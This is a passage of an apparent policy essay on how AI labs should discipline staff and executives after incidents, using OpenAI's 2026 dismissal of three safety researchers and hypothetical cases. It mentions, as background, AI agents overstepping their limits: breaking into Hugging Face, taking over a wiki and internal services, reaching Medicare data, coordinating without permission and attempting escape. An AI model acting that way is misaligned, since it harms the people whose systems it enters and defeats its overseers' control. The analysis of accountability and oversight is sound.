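OpenAI told reporters on 1 October that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, its research leaders issued a longer statement in reply to a letter the researchers had published about their dismissal. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). They denied that the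 dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Forlini reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

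#### The researchers' account

The three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled, and that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each remembers a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "No details on what I said or did or when," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

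Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting work and ignored her request, nearly a year earlier, to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. The violation must have been something else, perhaps what OpenAI believes she did with the information, but the company has not explained this publicly.

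Later in October, Balesni seemed less sure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Besides deliberate misconduct and a pretext, a third possibility is that investigators under pressure sincerely believed an accusation they had not tested well enough.

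#### What the disappearing messages can prove

An automatically deleted message may have contained a secret or something harmless. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and if many innocent people there use them, using them is weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI could still reasonably be suspicious, because someone passing on secrets would want to leave no record.

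Contact with Greenblatt is also weak evidence in Korbak's case, since Korbak's job included working with METR's investigators. Greenblatt denies that he gave confidential information to The Information. There were probably many other possible sources. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

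OpenAI would have a simpler case if it accused the researchers of discussing company business on an unapproved app. It could prove that without recovering any messages, as long as a clear rule existed and the researchers knew about it. But the case would be much less serious than one about a leak, and OpenAI would have to show that it treated other employees who used Signal the same way.

The company had good reason to take secrecy seriously. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No public report connects him to the three researchers, and a threat from one employee is not evidence against others.

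### Checking the dismissals against the list

The marks below depend on what was public by late November 2026. OpenAI's internal file might change several of them.

| Part | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Specific written charge | Not met | The researchers say they never received a written account of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has not publicly claimed otherwise |
| Access to the evidence | Unknown | Korbak says he got no details. Nobody has said publicly what evidence the others saw |
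| Time and expert help | Unknown | About a week passed between the phone inspections and the dismissals, but it is unclear whether the three knew what they had to answer or could get help |
| Impartial decision-maker | Unknown | OpenAI has not said who made the decision |
| Written reasons | Not met | Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and all three say they had no written explanation of the alleged violations |
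| Consistency with earlier cases | Unknown | OpenAI has not said how it treated other staff who used Signal or received sensitive material by mistake |
| Appeal | Unknown | OpenAI stands by its decision, but has not said whether the three could appeal |

The two "not met" marks rely on the researchers' account. The researchers have an interest in the dispute, but OpenAI has answered their letter in some detail without contradicting them on this point. People inside OpenAI had disagreed about METR's access to the company, and Korbak had argued for more of it. An impartial decision-maker would therefore need to have taken no side in that argument.

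A company can handle a dismissal badly and still be right about what the employee did, so these gaps don't show that the three were innocent or that OpenAI had a hidden motive. They also don't show that OpenAI broke the law, because a private employer in California generally owes its staff none of the seven parts. The researchers would need to rely on an exception, such as a promise in their contracts or a law against retaliation. Whether OpenAI was entitled to ask for the Signal chats depends partly on why it suspected each of the three, which it has not made public.

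In Britain, the lack of a charge and reasons would have seriously weakened OpenAI's defence, if the researchers had worked at the company long enough to claim unfair dismissal. In a German office with a works council, the dismissals would have been void unless OpenAI had first given the council its reasons.

#### Privacy as a reason for silence

OpenAI said it disclosed so little because it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. These are respectable reasons, since publishing the details could damage the researchers' prospects, reveal the information OpenAI wants to protect and complicate any lawsuit. If employers always answered public criticism by disclosing an employee's file, staff would have another reason to keep quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very critical of the company on his blog thezvi, also accepts that there can be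 legal, ethical and practical obstacles to sharing good reasons.

But privacy cannot explain why OpenAI would withhold the reasons from the researchers themselves. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust, it did not say whether it had told the three what that breach was. It may have told them in the meetings, but if it did not, they are answering an accusation without knowing what it is.

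OpenAI also gave up some of the benefit of its silence by announcing that the misconduct was worse than the researchers had described. The public heard a serious allegation but didn't learn enough to judge whether it was true. A fairer compromise would be to send each researcher a confidential statement of reasons and let them decide whether to publish it with any trade secrets removed. OpenAI could also ask someone independent to read the file and report only whether the evidence supported the stated reasons.

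#### Good-faith mistakes

OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes resembles a just culture. In this context, it also implies that the researchers' violations were not good-faith mistakes. That is a finding about their state of mind, which OpenAI has neither stated directly nor explained. If Wang's account of the email is true and complete, it describes the kind of mistake the company says it forgives. OpenAI evidently thinks the account is untrue or incomplete, but its staff can't know which part it disputes, so they can't tell how the promise would apply to them.

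### The Aschenbrenner dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner later replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI's human resources department had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Aschenbrenner believes the real reason for his dismissal was also that he had raised concerns.

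He says, though, that OpenAI told him explicitly which act he was fired for. He could therefore describe the document and argue that it was harmless, and others could judge whether sharing it justified dismissal. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse, and suggests that it may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 case. If so, OpenAI learned that a specific charge is easier to dispute, which is also why employees benefit from being given one.

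### Developments since late October

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

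The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. A letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply. If OpenAI answers, it could protect the researchers' privacy by asking for their consent or giving the lawmakers the details in confidence.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The assessors cannot use OpenAI's internal chat system, and the company limits which employees they may talk to. All three researchers criticised the arrangement.

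These agreements only partly meet a request in the researchers' letter. The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. An agreement with METR can specify what METR may see, but employees also need to know what they may tell METR's staff, which app they may use, and whom to ask when they are unsure.

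Anthropic made part of its own rule public when it announced a deal with METR in the autumn. According to the Journal, Anthropic employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model designs. An employee can still misjudge whether a detail belongs to one of those categories. But if Anthropic accuses someone of telling METR too much, it can at least name the category, and the employee can argue that the information fell outside it.

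## Choosing the sanction and deciding how senior it reaches

Once a lab has heard an employee's side and decided what she did, it has to choose a response and ask whether her managers' decisions mattered more than hers.

### The range of measures

Labs can usually choose from seven measures, which differ a great deal in how easily the lab can undo them.

| Measure | When it fits | Can the lab undo it? |
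|---|---|---|
| No action | The person did nothing wrong, or nobody can show that she did | Yes, if new evidence about her conduct appears |
| Coaching | She made an honest mistake or slipped into a risky habit | There is little to undo |
| Change of duties | The work would be safer with someone else for now | Mostly, though a colleague may have taken over her project |
| Suspended access | The lab has to stop further harm or protect evidence | Yes, if it is short and she keeps her pay |
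| Written warning | She knowingly broke a rule, but not gravely | Yes, by removing it from her file |
| Loss of pay | The breach was serious, or her bonus was meant to reward running the work safely | Yes, by paying it back with interest |
| Dismissal | She sabotaged something, hid evidence or was reckless | Only in part, even if she gets her job back |

Loss of pay normally means a smaller bonus or share award, because the law limits what an employer can deduct from wages. In California, for example, an employer generally can't charge an employee for the cost of a simple mistake.

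Some of these measures are penalties, while others only protect people, systems or evidence. Suspending access can be either. To tell which, the lab can ask whether it would do the same thing if it were certain the employee had done nothing wrong. If an agent may have used Dana's account, the lab should lock the account even if it trusts her completely. But if four colleagues have the same access and the lab locks out only Dana, it is treating her as a suspect and needs evidence to justify that.

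A protective measure can also turn into a penalty if it goes on too long. An engineer can catch up after two weeks without access, but after four months she may have missed a model launch and the bonus tied to it. In *Agoreyo v London Borough of Lambeth* (2019), the English Court of Appeal asked whether the employer had reasonable and proper cause to suspend a teacher, and thought it unhelpful to argue about whether suspension is a "neutral act". A lab should check every week or two that it still has reasonable and proper cause for a suspension, and should not count the missing weeks against the employee at her next review.

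Reversible measures suit provisional findings because new evidence may arrive. Suppose a panel is 60% sure that an engineer knowingly bypassed a control, and there is a 50% chance that another company's records will settle the question within three months. If the lab dismisses her now, it has a 40% chance of dismissing someone innocent. If it restricts her access, keeps paying her and waits, that risk falls to 20%, even if it would still dismiss her without the records. If the lab requires 80% certainty for a dismissal, it would keep her in that case, and the risk would fall to zero. Waiting means paying her for three months while she can't do all of her job.

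### A date for reopening the case

A lab that acts before it knows the cause should put a review date in the decision itself. Otherwise everyone who remembers the case will be busy with something else by the time the evidence turns up. A clause for Dana, in the version where she skipped the approval, might read:

> We have given you a written warning because you opened the test network without an approval you knew you needed. We do not know whether your change let the files out, and the warning does not depend on whether it did. We will review this decision on 1 June, or sooner if we get the missing traffic records or find that someone or something else used your account. If new evidence clears you, we will withdraw the warning and pay any bonus you lost because of it. We will not increase the penalty if we learn that your change caused the harm.

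The last sentence follows from judging conduct by what a person knew, though it may seem too generous. But if new evidence about her conduct emerges, such as an old message showing that she had been told the model was trying to escape, the lab can open a new case with a new charge and a new hearing.

It is sensible to review the case at six months and again at a year, since Anthropic needed about a year to publish its explanation of the blackmail results. After the second review, the lab should reopen the case only for evidence in the employee's favour, so that she doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a final answer. The review clause is useless if the lab deletes the logs or its only copy of the model in the meantime.

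### When the decision was someone else's

Deadlines and staffing levels are somebody's decisions, even if they look like part of the background by the time of an incident. Responsibility should move up to a manager who had the power to change such a condition, had good reason to think it dangerous, and left their staff no reasonable way around it. If one on-call engineer receives 300 alerts in a night and misses the important one, the lab should start with whoever decided that one person was enough. If staff can meet Friday's deadline only by skipping a network review, it should start with whoever set the deadline. The engineer is still responsible for what she was free to choose. If she edited the log afterwards, for example, she should answer for that even if she couldn't have read every alert.

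Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, applies this reasoning to OpenAI. The company chose to build a model with these abilities, set the goals and conditions of the test, and deliberately switched off safeguards. Branch writes that these choices "presumably landed on Altman's desk", but a disciplinary panel would need evidence that they did. If they reached Sam Altman, the panel should ask what he was told about the risk, and if they didn't, who decided that he didn't need to see them.

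Some decisions can only have come from senior staff. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The choice not to disclose the episode was separate from anything the engineers running the agents had done. In September OpenAI published a framework under which researchers report such behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If OpenAI records those decisions, it should be possible to find out who decided not to investigate a case further.

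Companies often sanction only the person closest to the incident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots handled the aircraft badly, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

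A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the strength and the limits of this idea. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, and some months before the crash it had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

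That looks like a textbook crumple zone, except that Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for much of the drive. Elish's idea explains why blame tends to fall on a particular person, but it can't establish that the person was faultless. An inquiry still has to examine what Vasquez did, and it should also examine Uber's decision to leave her alone for hours with a task that people are known to do badly.

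The idea also fits AI labs less neatly because nobody sits at the controls while thousands of agents run overnight, so there may be no obvious operator to blame. The nearest human might be the person on call, as on 27 June, or a contractor such as Irregular, which several labs blamed for their tests. An executive who approved a dangerous test may also invoke the idea by describing himself as a scapegoat for "the system", although he had more control over the system than almost anyone.

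### What OpenAI changed, and who oversees it

In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out changes that should make it easier to find out who made which decisions. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. Severity levels will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and how they must respond. The triggers include an agent trying to cross a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, or getting round another company's security. OpenAI will also specify which teams must join a response, and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

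The right to approve a restart may matter most. Agents took administrator control of an internal service on 26 June, and responders discovered this on 5 July. In its narrative, OpenAI wrote only that its cyber tests "resumed on July 7", without saying who approved the restart or what that person had heard about the message board. Naming the approver would at least let a reviewer know whom to ask. In August, though, OpenAI described most of this protocol as something it "will" do.

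Decision rights can also shift blame onto people who aren't free to use them. An on-call engineer may have a written right to pause a run but know that her director will be furious if she delays a launch. If she lets the run continue and the model escapes, she is responsible on paper for a choice she was never really free to make. A lab can reduce this problem by requiring any manager who wants to resume a paused run to take over the decision in writing, under his own name. The 30-minute rule also helps, because it makes pausing the expected response.

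Two bodies oversee OpenAI's safety decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders inside the company, assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Under rules OpenAI adopted in 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time and could override their advice, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. OpenAI's board could overrule him. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When the committee became independent in 2024, it could delay a model's release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

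OpenAI said that these safety governance processes had covered its Hugging Face investigation and repairs. They are useful for overseeing repairs but a poor way to judge people, because anyone who advised on the safeguards before a test has a stake in finding that those safeguards were reasonable. It would be better to give questions about senior staff to board members who had not approved the work and who have their own lawyer and investigator.

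OpenAI's public documents describe who advises and who decides, but not what happens to someone who decides badly. The chapter on responsibility in the *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns compliance with California's frontier AI law to one OpenAI company and compliance with the EU's code of practice to another, whose board oversees the risk in Europe. The chapter names no executive. OpenAI may have rules on personal consequences in its contracts or bonus plans, which it has no duty to publish.

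The lack of intermediate sanctions matters more at the top, because without them a board can only dismiss a chief executive or do nothing. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he was back within days. Cutting his pay might not have had much effect either, since he had told the US Senate that year that he owned no shares in OpenAI and took only a small salary. A board in that position would do better to restrict what the chief executive may approve alone.

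Even when a policy is clear, someone has to decide whether it applies. In July, some safety experts argued that the models behind the break-in might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). If the experts were right, the decision not to pause was made at a senior level.

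### Holding executives to account without proving cause

Finance has the most developed system for this. Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled during the financial crisis to connect individuals to decisions made by committees. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager under the "duty of responsibility", but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

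The regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, so a bad event alone is not enough. It does not have to show that the manager caused the breach, or that the missing steps would have stopped it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before that part of the law took effect. Which steps are reasonable depends on the manager's job. A lab's head of security would not have to read every alert, but she might have to check that somebody did and that serious ones reached her.

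Regulators have seldom punished anyone under the regime. By 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority had opened a few dozen investigations into senior managers, and one had ended in a fine. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The fine was for his own act and had little to do with his supervision of others.

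The case of the bank TSB is a closer parallel to an AI lab. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. In particular, it found that he had too easily accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready. The regulator used a conduct rule worded similarly to the duty of responsibility. The duty itself seems to have produced no published fine in its early years.

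Supporters say the regime works mainly by making managers more careful in advance. In a survey that the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, about 95% of firms thought it had improved individual behaviour, although firms have some reason to answer their own regulator favourably. The written statements of responsibility are probably the part most worth copying, because a lab could draw them up with little effort and without waiting for a law.

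The United States has concentrated on pay. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies when misconduct forces a public company to correct its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can then make the chief executive and the finance chief return their bonuses and share profits from the following year, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2009, the SEC first used this power against an executive it did not accuse of wrongdoing, Maynard Jenkins of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, who settled for $2.8 million.

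A newer SEC rule has required companies listed on American exchanges to have their own recovery policies since December 2023. A company that corrects its accounts must recover any bonus from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the correct figures, even if nobody was at fault. Law firms' early reviews suggested that most companies that corrected their accounts found nothing to recover, often because the bonuses had not depended on the wrong figures.

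Both American rules depend on whether an executive kept money that the company's actual results did not justify, so they avoid the question of cause. This test is simple and fairly just, but it would rarely apply to an AI incident. A model can break into another company without making the lab's accounts wrong, and neither rule covers a lab with no publicly traded shares.

Boards can choose to go further. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed 46,000-year-old rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. Its board found no single cause or error that directly led to the destruction, but still cut three executives' bonuses by a total of about £3.8 million, including £2.7 million from the chief executive. Investors and Aboriginal groups considered this too little, and within weeks the company announced that all three would leave. The facts had barely changed in between, which suggests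 that public anger influenced the second decision as much as any view of the executives' conduct did.

Data breaches have led to similar cuts. Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive, lost her 2016 bonus over the handling of a large breach. In 2025 the airline Qantas reduced its executives' annual bonuses by 15 percentage points after hackers took the details of millions of customers. At Microsoft, Satya Nadella asked the board to consider security failures when setting his 2024 pay, and his cash bonus came to about $5.2 million, roughly half what it would otherwise have been. His total pay still rose to about $79 million. Nobody keeps a full register of such cuts, so their frequency is unknown. The well-known ones followed events that publicly embarrassed the company.

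Some boards have rewarded executives after a fatal accident. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig on which eleven people died in 2010. The company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. After an outcry, the executives donated the safety portion of their bonuses.

Cutting an executive's bonus because of a bad outcome is easier to defend if the bonus was a reward for results, though it still seems to conflict with the principle that conduct matters more than luck. An executive who benefits when a model sells better than expected can reasonably lose something when it breaks into someone else's servers. But the company should say that it is cutting the bonus because of results and that the cut is not a finding of fault. If the board believes the executive was careless, it has to tell her what she is accused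 of and give her a hearing, as it would for anyone else.

### Blaming the culture

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports, and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was at fault. He writes, in extracts on thezvi, that labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup and planning that "inevitable human error does not open a door to disaster". If error is inevitable, identifying the person who made a mistake will not prevent another one.

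Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework, and overseen the reports on 12 launches. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience in aviation or nuclear reactor safety. He blames this on confidence about "being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He also thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

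OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused training more than once by then. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, went further and called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had worked for models a year earlier were no longer enough.

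California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and his office said it was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

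Even if California wins, the penalty may not fall on any individual. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the defendants as two OpenAI organisations and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may name later. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and its orders about how OpenAI runs its tests might cost far more.

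Robinson's argument is a good reason not to stop at the on-call engineer. But blaming "the culture" can also become a way of blaming nobody. A culture consists partly of decisions that somebody made, such as whom to hire, whom to promote, and what to say to an employee who asks for a delay. An inquiry can examine those decisions. For example, it might review the last ten requests to postpone a test and find out who refused them and why. If one executive refused nine without reading the risk assessment, that is evidence about the executive's conduct as well as the lab's culture.

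Senior people sometimes accept responsibility on behalf of a company without saying who was responsible. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry at which Altman had declined to appear. An OpenAI model had got into non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

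Kwon said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He didn't say who those people were or whether any of them could have approved a call to a minister. He promised that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened.

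The delay is much easier to judge than the breach. Investigators can ask who knew in August, who could have told Australia, and why that took until September. If OpenAI had no rule on notification, whoever should have written one is mainly at fault. Kwon's apology gave Australia part of what it was owed, an acknowledgement and a promise, but a company apology doesn't settle whether any executive should face consequences.

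### One case from engineer to chief executive

Suppose again that Dana skipped the approval, and that she is the most junior person involved. Nobody has established which opening the model used or why it sent the files. The inquiry found the following about the people above her.

Approvals usually took two days. Her team lead told her to install the software by evening and "sort out the approval later". The head of testing, who had set Thursday's deadline, received a monthly report showing that staff skipped the approval for about a third of network changes, but she had not changed the deadlines or the process. The security director had found the older opening in March, reported it twice in writing, and asked for one more engineer to close it and others like it. The chief executive refused. He also approved testing without live monitoring so that the model could launch on time, without asking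 about the risk assessment attached to the request.

| Person | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Coaching, and a second person checks her network changes for two weeks | She knew the rule, but her team lead told her to break it and many colleagues did the same |
| Team lead | Written warning for six months, and someone else handles approvals in that time | He knew the rule and told a junior colleague to ignore it |
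| Head of testing | Loses a fifth of her annual bonus, and has a month to repair the approval process | She had regular evidence that staff were skipping a control and did nothing about it |
| Security director | No action | She found the danger, reported it and asked for what she needed to remove it |
| Chief executive | Loses half of his annual bonus, and for a year needs the board's consent to test without live monitoring | He accepted a serious risk on behalf of other people without looking at the assessment |

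The measures are heavier for more senior people because of what each person knew and could change. Seniority alone isn't a reason for a penalty, which is why the security director doesn't lose pay. Having a second person check Dana's work and limiting the chief executive's powers are protective measures, so the lab could impose them within days. The warning and the bonus cuts are penalties and have to wait for a hearing.

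The chief executive might answer that he turns down requests for staff every week and can't be punished for each one that ends badly. He would be right about the extra engineer if he had weighed the request and spent the money on a more urgent repair. He can't say the same about the monitoring, because he never looked at the assessment. The board would have that complaint even if the model had stayed where it was.

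He can't decide his own case, and he shouldn't decide the head of testing's either, because his launch date set her deadline. Independent board members should decide both cases before the lab announces anything about Dana or her team lead. Otherwise the two junior cases will be over in a fortnight, while the board is still choosing its lawyers, and staff will conclude that the engineers were to blame.

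The lab reviews all five decisions after six months. If the missing traffic records arrive by then and show that the files left through the older opening, Dana's coaching still stands, because it never depended on which opening the files left through. The chief executive's penalty doesn't grow either. If the lab finds that an agent had taken over the team lead's account and written the message telling Dana to sort out the approval later, it should withdraw the team lead's warning and repay any money it cost him. Dana's position hardly changes, since she had every reason to think the message was his.

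## How discipline affects the reporting of incidents

If a lab disciplines an employee for a skipped approval that she reported herself, her colleagues will probably report less next time. A simple calculation can show how heavy a sanction must be to have this effect.

### When silence is the cheaper choice

Suppose an engineer discovers that she left a test network open overnight, and nobody else has noticed. Let *q* be the chance that the lab blames her if she reports it, and *S* the severity of the sanction. Let *b* be what she gains by reporting, such as help with the repair and an easier conscience. Finally, let *d* be the chance that the lab discovers her silence, and *C* the penalty for concealment. She will report if:

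*q* × *S* − *b* < *d* × *C*

The left and right sides are her expected losses from reporting and from staying silent. With invented values of *q* = 0.3, *S* = 10, *b* = 1, *d* = 0.1 and *C* = 15, her expected loss is 2 if she reports and 1.5 if she stays silent, so she stays silent. If the lab halves the sanction to 5, her expected loss from reporting falls to 0.5 and she reports.

The lab could instead raise the penalty for concealment. At *C* = 25, the expected penalty for silence is 2.5, so she reports even with the original sanction. But this works only if the lab has a fair chance of discovering the concealment. After a near miss, the chance of detection, *d*, might be 0.01, which reduces the expected penalty to 0.25 even at the higher *C*. She would then stay silent even if the lab also halved the sanction. Near misses are the least harmful warnings a lab can get, and staff will often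 report them only if the sanctions are mild.

When nobody knows why a model misbehaved, *q* is hard to predict. With a sanction of 10 and the other values as before, the engineer should report only if *q* is below 0.25. She might expect anything from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on what researchers conclude months later, and if she is cautious she will plan for 0.5 and not report. The lab can cap the sanction so that she doesn't have to guess. If the cap is below 2.5, she does better by reporting even if she is certain to be blamed.

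Few people make the calculation that the model describes. Many report because they think it is right, or stay silent to protect a friend. The model also assumes that the engineer recognises an incident and knows whom to tell. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May 2026, but the information did not reach the responders who needed it in July. Nothing public suggests that fear was the reason, and milder sanctions would not have helped if the team did not think of it as an incident. The model also starts after the mistake, so it does not cover whether the threat of a sanction makes people more careful beforehand.

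### What aviation offers people who report

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports and sends each reporter a slip as proof of filing. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime.

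If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

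The immunity protects pilots from punishment, but the FAA can still record that they broke a rule. The ten-day limit for reporting suits incidents with an unclear cause, because pilots have to report before anyone has finished investigating. Dana would not qualify for immunity if she had knowingly skipped an approval.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that many people will report on these terms, but nobody ran a comparison to show how many would have reported without immunity.

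Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported that they had let two aircraft get too close. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. According to Peter Nørbjerg, who described the change in 2003, air traffic control reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

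Most such events must have gone unreported before, since flying in Denmark had not become sixty times as dangerous. But the law both gave immunity to people who reported and made silence an offence, so the figures don't show how much immunity contributed by itself. A lab that copies only the immunity should expect a smaller effect.

### Why more reports can be good news

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight units in two hospitals and found higher recorded rates of drug errors in the units whose nurse managers got better ratings. She had expected well-run teams to make fewer mistakes. Investigators recorded errors over about six months, using patients' charts and regular visits, while Edmondson surveyed staff about their managers and teamwork. The recorded error rates varied roughly tenfold across the units.

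A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that people in the units with more recorded errors talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that these units were probably hiding fewer errors, not making more. This conclusion is plausible but unproven, because the study covered only eight units and its error counts left out any errors that nobody revealed.

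Incident reports can increase even when incidents decrease. If a lab has 100 incidents in a year and staff report 20% of them, it gets 20 reports. If it has 80 incidents the next year and staff report 60%, it gets 48. A manager who sees reports more than double may think safety is getting worse and start punishing people. Reports would then probably fall, and the lab would learn less about its incidents.

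### The case for sanctions

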